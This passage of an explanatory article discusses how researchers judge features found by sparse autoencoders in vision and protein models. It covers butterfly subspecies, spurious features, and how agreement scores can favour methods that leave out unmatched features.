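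To estimate that, researchers can hide labels they already have and see whether a method finds the concepts anyway. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with *Heliconius* butterflies, whose subspecies can be hard to tell apart because they mimic each other. They trained an autoencoder without any labels for the butterflies' traits, then ranked its features by how well each one separated two subspecies:

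selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here p is the proportion of photograph pairs, one from each subspecies, in which the photograph of the first subspecies activates the feature more (ties count as half). If p is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. For several pairs of subspecies, the features near the top of the ranking corresponded to traits that experts use to tell the two subspecies apart.

So an unlabelled feature can be one that an expert would recognise. But the ranking would also favour a feature that responded to a difference in how people photographed the two subspecies, so someone still has to inspect the features. Beattie and colleagues present the result as preparation for discovering unknown traits, which they leave to future work.

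### Unmatched features that proved to be spurious

An unmatched feature can be spurious in two ways, which call for opposite responses. Sometimes the network does use the feature, but the feature has nothing to do with the subject. The pink square that Kondapaneni and colleagues pasted onto photographs of the Common Eider is an extreme case. The square isn't a field mark of the species, but an explanation should include it because the network's use of it is the most important fact about how the network recognises eiders.

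*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool for finding such features. It can compare the parts of a network with a list of what experts expect, such as the ABCDE rule for recognising melanoma by a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. It can also trace a suspicious part back to the training images associated with it. The expert list helps decide what to inspect, but a mismatch doesn't prove that a feature reflects an accidental association, because a feature like the one for tumour and fat would also have been missing from the list. A better test is whether the feature still predicts the right answer on pictures from a different source, where an accidental association should disappear.

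In other cases, the feature is a by-product of the explanation method. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few features in FaCT's early layers that were active in every picture. Deleting them sharply reduced accuracy, which would normally suggest they were important concepts. The researchers think these features store the network's average activations, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. If so, they don't represent anything specific in the picture, and it would be a mistake to call them unfamiliar concepts. Checking how often each feature was active revealed this, which a deletion test alone wouldn't have done.

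### What the score rewards

If unmatched features count against a method, researchers can improve its score by leaving them out. Suppose a network's answer depends equally on ten features, six of which match human labels. One method reports all ten, so 60% of its features match. Another reports only the six, so 100% match, but it omits 40% of what produced the answer. A score based on the share of matched features favours the second method. A score that takes the best match for each label, like the one in *Less Is More*, is the same for both methods, even though the first reports more of what produced the answer.

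This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers try many settings and keep the ones that score best. When Mencattini and colleagues decided how many of Spatial-SAE's features should be smooth, they first kept the settings within half a percentage point of the best agreement, then compared how well those settings reconstructed the activations. They were more cautious about the strength of the penalty. In one version, a setting ten times stronger raised normalised F1 to 71.0% but lowered reconstruction to 35.1%. They rejected penalties of that strength because reconstruction suffered too much, but would have had no reason to do so if agreement had been their only criterion.

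Counting labelled features can also favour the less interesting representation. *RumiFold* (2026) applies autoencoders to a language model trained to fold proteins and reason about what they do. Only 13.7% of the features in one version matched a database label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The activations the model received from an older protein network contained more labelled features in total, but most of these detected protein families. Training the model to fold proteins added features for specific sites within proteins.

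Someone who wants readable features may reasonably prefer a method with high agreement, as Mencattini and colleagues openly do. The problem arises when readers take the same score as evidence that the method describes the network well. To prevent this, researchers could report how much of the network's answer comes from the matched features and how much from the rest. In the example with ten features, the figures would be 60% and 40% for both methods, so leaving out the four unmatched features would no longer help. FaCT can already provide these figures because its contributions add up to the score for the network's answer. For an ordinary network, researchers would have to estimate them, for instance by measuring how closely the matched features alone reproduce its output.
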